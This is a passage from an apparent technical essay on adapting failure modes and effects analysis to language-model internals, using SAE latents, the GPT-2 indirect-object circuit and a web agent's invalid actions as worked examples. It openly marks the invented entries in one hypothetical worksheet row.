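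Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give a good example of how to define an observable deviation in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They discovered the known-entity and unknown-entity latents in Gemma 2 2B that Che and Li later tested. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each latent was active on the names in each group. An activation of the unknown-entity latent on a known name is therefore an observable deviation, although some names may be in the wrong group because the model guessed.

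Effects are easier to establish in designed software than in a language model. NASA describes software FMEA as supposing that a component fails and tracing the consequences to the final result. It warns that many failures will cause no problem because the design already handles them. Nobody can trace a feature's consequences through a language model by reading its weights, so researchers have to intervene on the feature instead. The intervention should use activations as large as those the model actually produces. Ferrando and colleagues made the model refuse almost every question by adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity latent's direction, but Che and Li found hardly any effect at the latent's natural values.

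Ferrando and colleagues also found some evidence on the other side. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. But this edit acts on every layer and token at once, so it doesn't show what happens when the latent is wrongly active on one name. The latent meets the first two requirements, but it is doubtful that it meets the third.

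The rate needs a named input distribution because the same feature can be wrong far more often in one use than in another. Similarly, the NRC staff warned that the past frequency of a failure mode in digital safety systems does little to predict its future frequency, because the systems and their surroundings differ.

### The "cryptographic keys" latent as a row

The strongest correlate of failure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is latent 17,491 in GPT-2 small. It is a good test case because it has a published label and measured rates. Here is an attempt at its worksheet row.

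| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Latent 17,491 of a public SAE for layer 8 |
| Function | Mark references to cryptographic keys |
| Failure mode | Commission: active on ordinary keys |
| Cause | Not established; probably a label that is too narrow |
| Local effect | Not established |
| System effect | None shown |
| Occurrence | 45 of 300 prompts in the audit |

The entry under "Function" is only the label, and the row disappears if the analyst writes "mark the word 'keys'" instead.

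The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts on which the latent was active, but ablating the latent did not correct these failures. A row with "wrong name" under "System effect" therefore does not meet the third requirement.

The occurrence figure is accurate for the audit and nowhere else. The 45 prompts are the ones that mention "the keys", and they make up 15% of the total only because the researchers chose at random among eight objects. If q is the share of prompts with "the keys", and each kind of prompt keeps its own failure rate, the model fails the task at a rate of

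failure rate = q × 42/45 + (1 − q) × 19/255

With q = 0.15 this is 0.140 + 0.063 = 0.203, which is the 20.3% the audit measured. With q = 0.01 it is 0.009 + 0.074 = 0.083.

| Prompts with "the keys" | Prompts on which the latent is active | Task failure rate | Failures on which the latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.4% | 93% |
| 15% (the audit) | 15% | 20.3% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | 8.3% | 11% |

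The model and the latent are the same in every row. An engineer who copied "15%" into a worksheet for a product whose users rarely mention keys would overstate the latent's spurious activations fifteenfold. A valve's occurrence score also depends on how people use it, but its manufacturer can publish a failure rate for normal service. A language model has no normal service, so the latent's failure rate reflects the use as much as the latent itself.

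### A row that meets all four requirements

The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced in the names task come closest to supplying a valid row. The item is the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small send to the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues described its function in 2022, years before anyone collected these errors. The signal should steer the Name Movers away from the name that occurs twice, but it steers them towards the repeated name on sentences like the one in which Courtney gives someone a bone.

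Copying the changed signal into the isolated circuit reproduced 120 of the errors the model made on 26,000 prompts, but the worksheet has to list the effect in the full model. Suppose a researcher replaces the signal in the full model with the signal from a similar sentence that the model gets right, and this corrects 100 of the 120 errors. Suppose also that a delivery firm uses the model to record who received each parcel, and that its sentences have the same mix of templates, names and objects as the test prompts.

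| Column | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads | Published |
| Function | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name | Published |
| Failure mode | Value: the signal steers them towards it | Published |
| Cause | Earlier heads add information about the object | Published, for most of these errors |
| Local effect | The Name Movers copy the repeated name | Published |
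| System effect | Wrong recipient; restoring the signal corrects 100 of 120 errors | **Invented** |
| Occurrence | 100 in 26,000, or 0.38%, on this mix of sentences | **Follows from the invented result** |
| Severity | 5: a parcel is hard to trace | **Invented** |
| Detection | 8: both names are plausible | **Invented** |

The occurrence figure includes only errors that the intervention confirmed. The signal may also go wrong on sentences where the rest of the model still produces the right name. These would be failures of the same part with no system effect.

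The "Cause" column can follow a rule from SHARD, in which analysts first consider faults in the flow or its source, then faulty inputs to the source, and finally wrong commands to a working source. The published evidence suggests a faulty input, because changing the information about the object corrected most of the errors in the enlarged circuit.

So a part inside a language model can have a valid FMEA row, except that one experiment is missing. But several research groups spent years producing this row for one of the most studied circuits in any model, and it covers less than 0.5% of the sentences.

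### Severity and detection

Severity describes a failure's effect, so an internal part has no severity of its own. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) quotes the usual FMEA rule of considering a failure's effects on the next assembly up, the final product and the customer. Even at that level, severity varies with the situation. *The missing link* (2021), on perception in self-driving cars, notes that the same mistake, failing to detect a vehicle, may be hazardous if the vehicle is close and harmless if it is far away.

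General-purpose software has the same problem. Pumfrey argues that nobody can make a complete safety case for an operating system without knowing where people will use it. Its supplier can still list the properties it guarantees and the evidence for them. Similarly, the developer of a language model could publish how often each confirmed internal failure happens on each kind of input and how it affects the answer. Each company that uses the model would then add its own mix of inputs and its own severity scores.

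SHARD separates the question of whether a deviation could be detected at all from the question of whether the system contains something that detects it. For features, the first question is already difficult. To detect that the feature for French is inactive on a French message, a product needs another way to identify the language. If it had a reliable one, it could use that instead of the feature. Testers can detect such errors before release with help from people who read French, but a worksheet for a running product needs a detection score for ordinary use.

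A latent can also be used to detect another failure. Latent 17,491 would have flagged 69% of the failures in the audit, but only 11% if just 1% of the prompts mentioned keys. According to the audit, anyone who builds such a monitor has to choose its threshold using the real workload. The detection score therefore depends on the input distribution too, and an engineer who uses the audit's figures for another product would get both scores wrong.

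### Part or cause?

Most of these difficulties shrink if the row describes a function that users need and lists the internal event only under "Cause". *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can be entered this way. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carried out tasks on live websites and had to choose each action from a list of those available. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that was not listed.

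At this level the row is almost complete. The function is to choose an action from the list, and the deviation is choosing one that is not on it. The rate is measured on a named set of tasks, and the effect is that the agent attempts an action that is not available on the page. A few lines of ordinary code can detect the failure by comparing the chosen action with the list.

The researchers had much less success in finding which component caused the failure. Their best adjustment of chosen attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. The model also relied on different information in different cases. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list of actions. Pushing the activations along a single direction corrected 85% of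 the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid, but much of this effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt presented the list. An engineer could enter that direction under "Cause" as a probable contributor. Giving it a separate row would require a function, and nobody has stated one that holds for both ways of presenting the list.

Other engineers already work at this level. The NRC staff described failure modes by how behaviour changes at a system's output, and considered more detailed lists for individual software tasks useful mainly for diagnosis. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes CFMEA, a version of FMEA that Salay and others developed for perception models.

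The number of rows is another reason to start with the function. With three guide words, the 24,576 latents of one SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small would need 73,728 rows. In one of Pumfrey's trials, a team of five took two days to analyse seven flows, partly because they were also discussing the method. He recommends working backwards from the outputs, since software can cause harm only through them, and spending little time on anything that feeds only harmless outputs. Few parts of a language model could be skipped this way, because nearly every part can influence every answer, but an analyst who starts from a harmful answer at least knows where to look first.

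A worksheet organised by function can, however, hide what failures have in common. If one feature contributes to errors in translation, search and customer service, it will appear under "Cause" in three separate rows, and nobody may notice that a single repair would help with all of them. The same mistake can also have different causes that need different repairs. A recipe assistant may suggest peanuts to a nut-free household because it did not represent the restriction or because another signal outweighed it.

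A worksheet that starts from observed failures also omits faults that have not yet caused a failure. Close analysis of parts can find such faults. The NRC staff report that a Korean institute applied software FMEA to one small, critical module and found a defect that testing and formal verification could not find. The institute did not claim that the method would work for large systems, and a language model is a very large system. The effort may still be worthwhile for the few parts that a product depends on most.

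The best default is therefore to enter the failed function as the row and the internal event as its cause, with an identifier that stays the same wherever that event appears. SHARD already numbers and cross-references its deviations, so an engineer could search the worksheet for everything one feature contributes to. An internal event should get its own row once it meets all four requirements. They are much easier to meet when a product reads the part directly. For example, a company that sorts its messages with the feature for French has itself stated the feature's function, and it can show the effect by changing the feature's reading and checking where the message goes.
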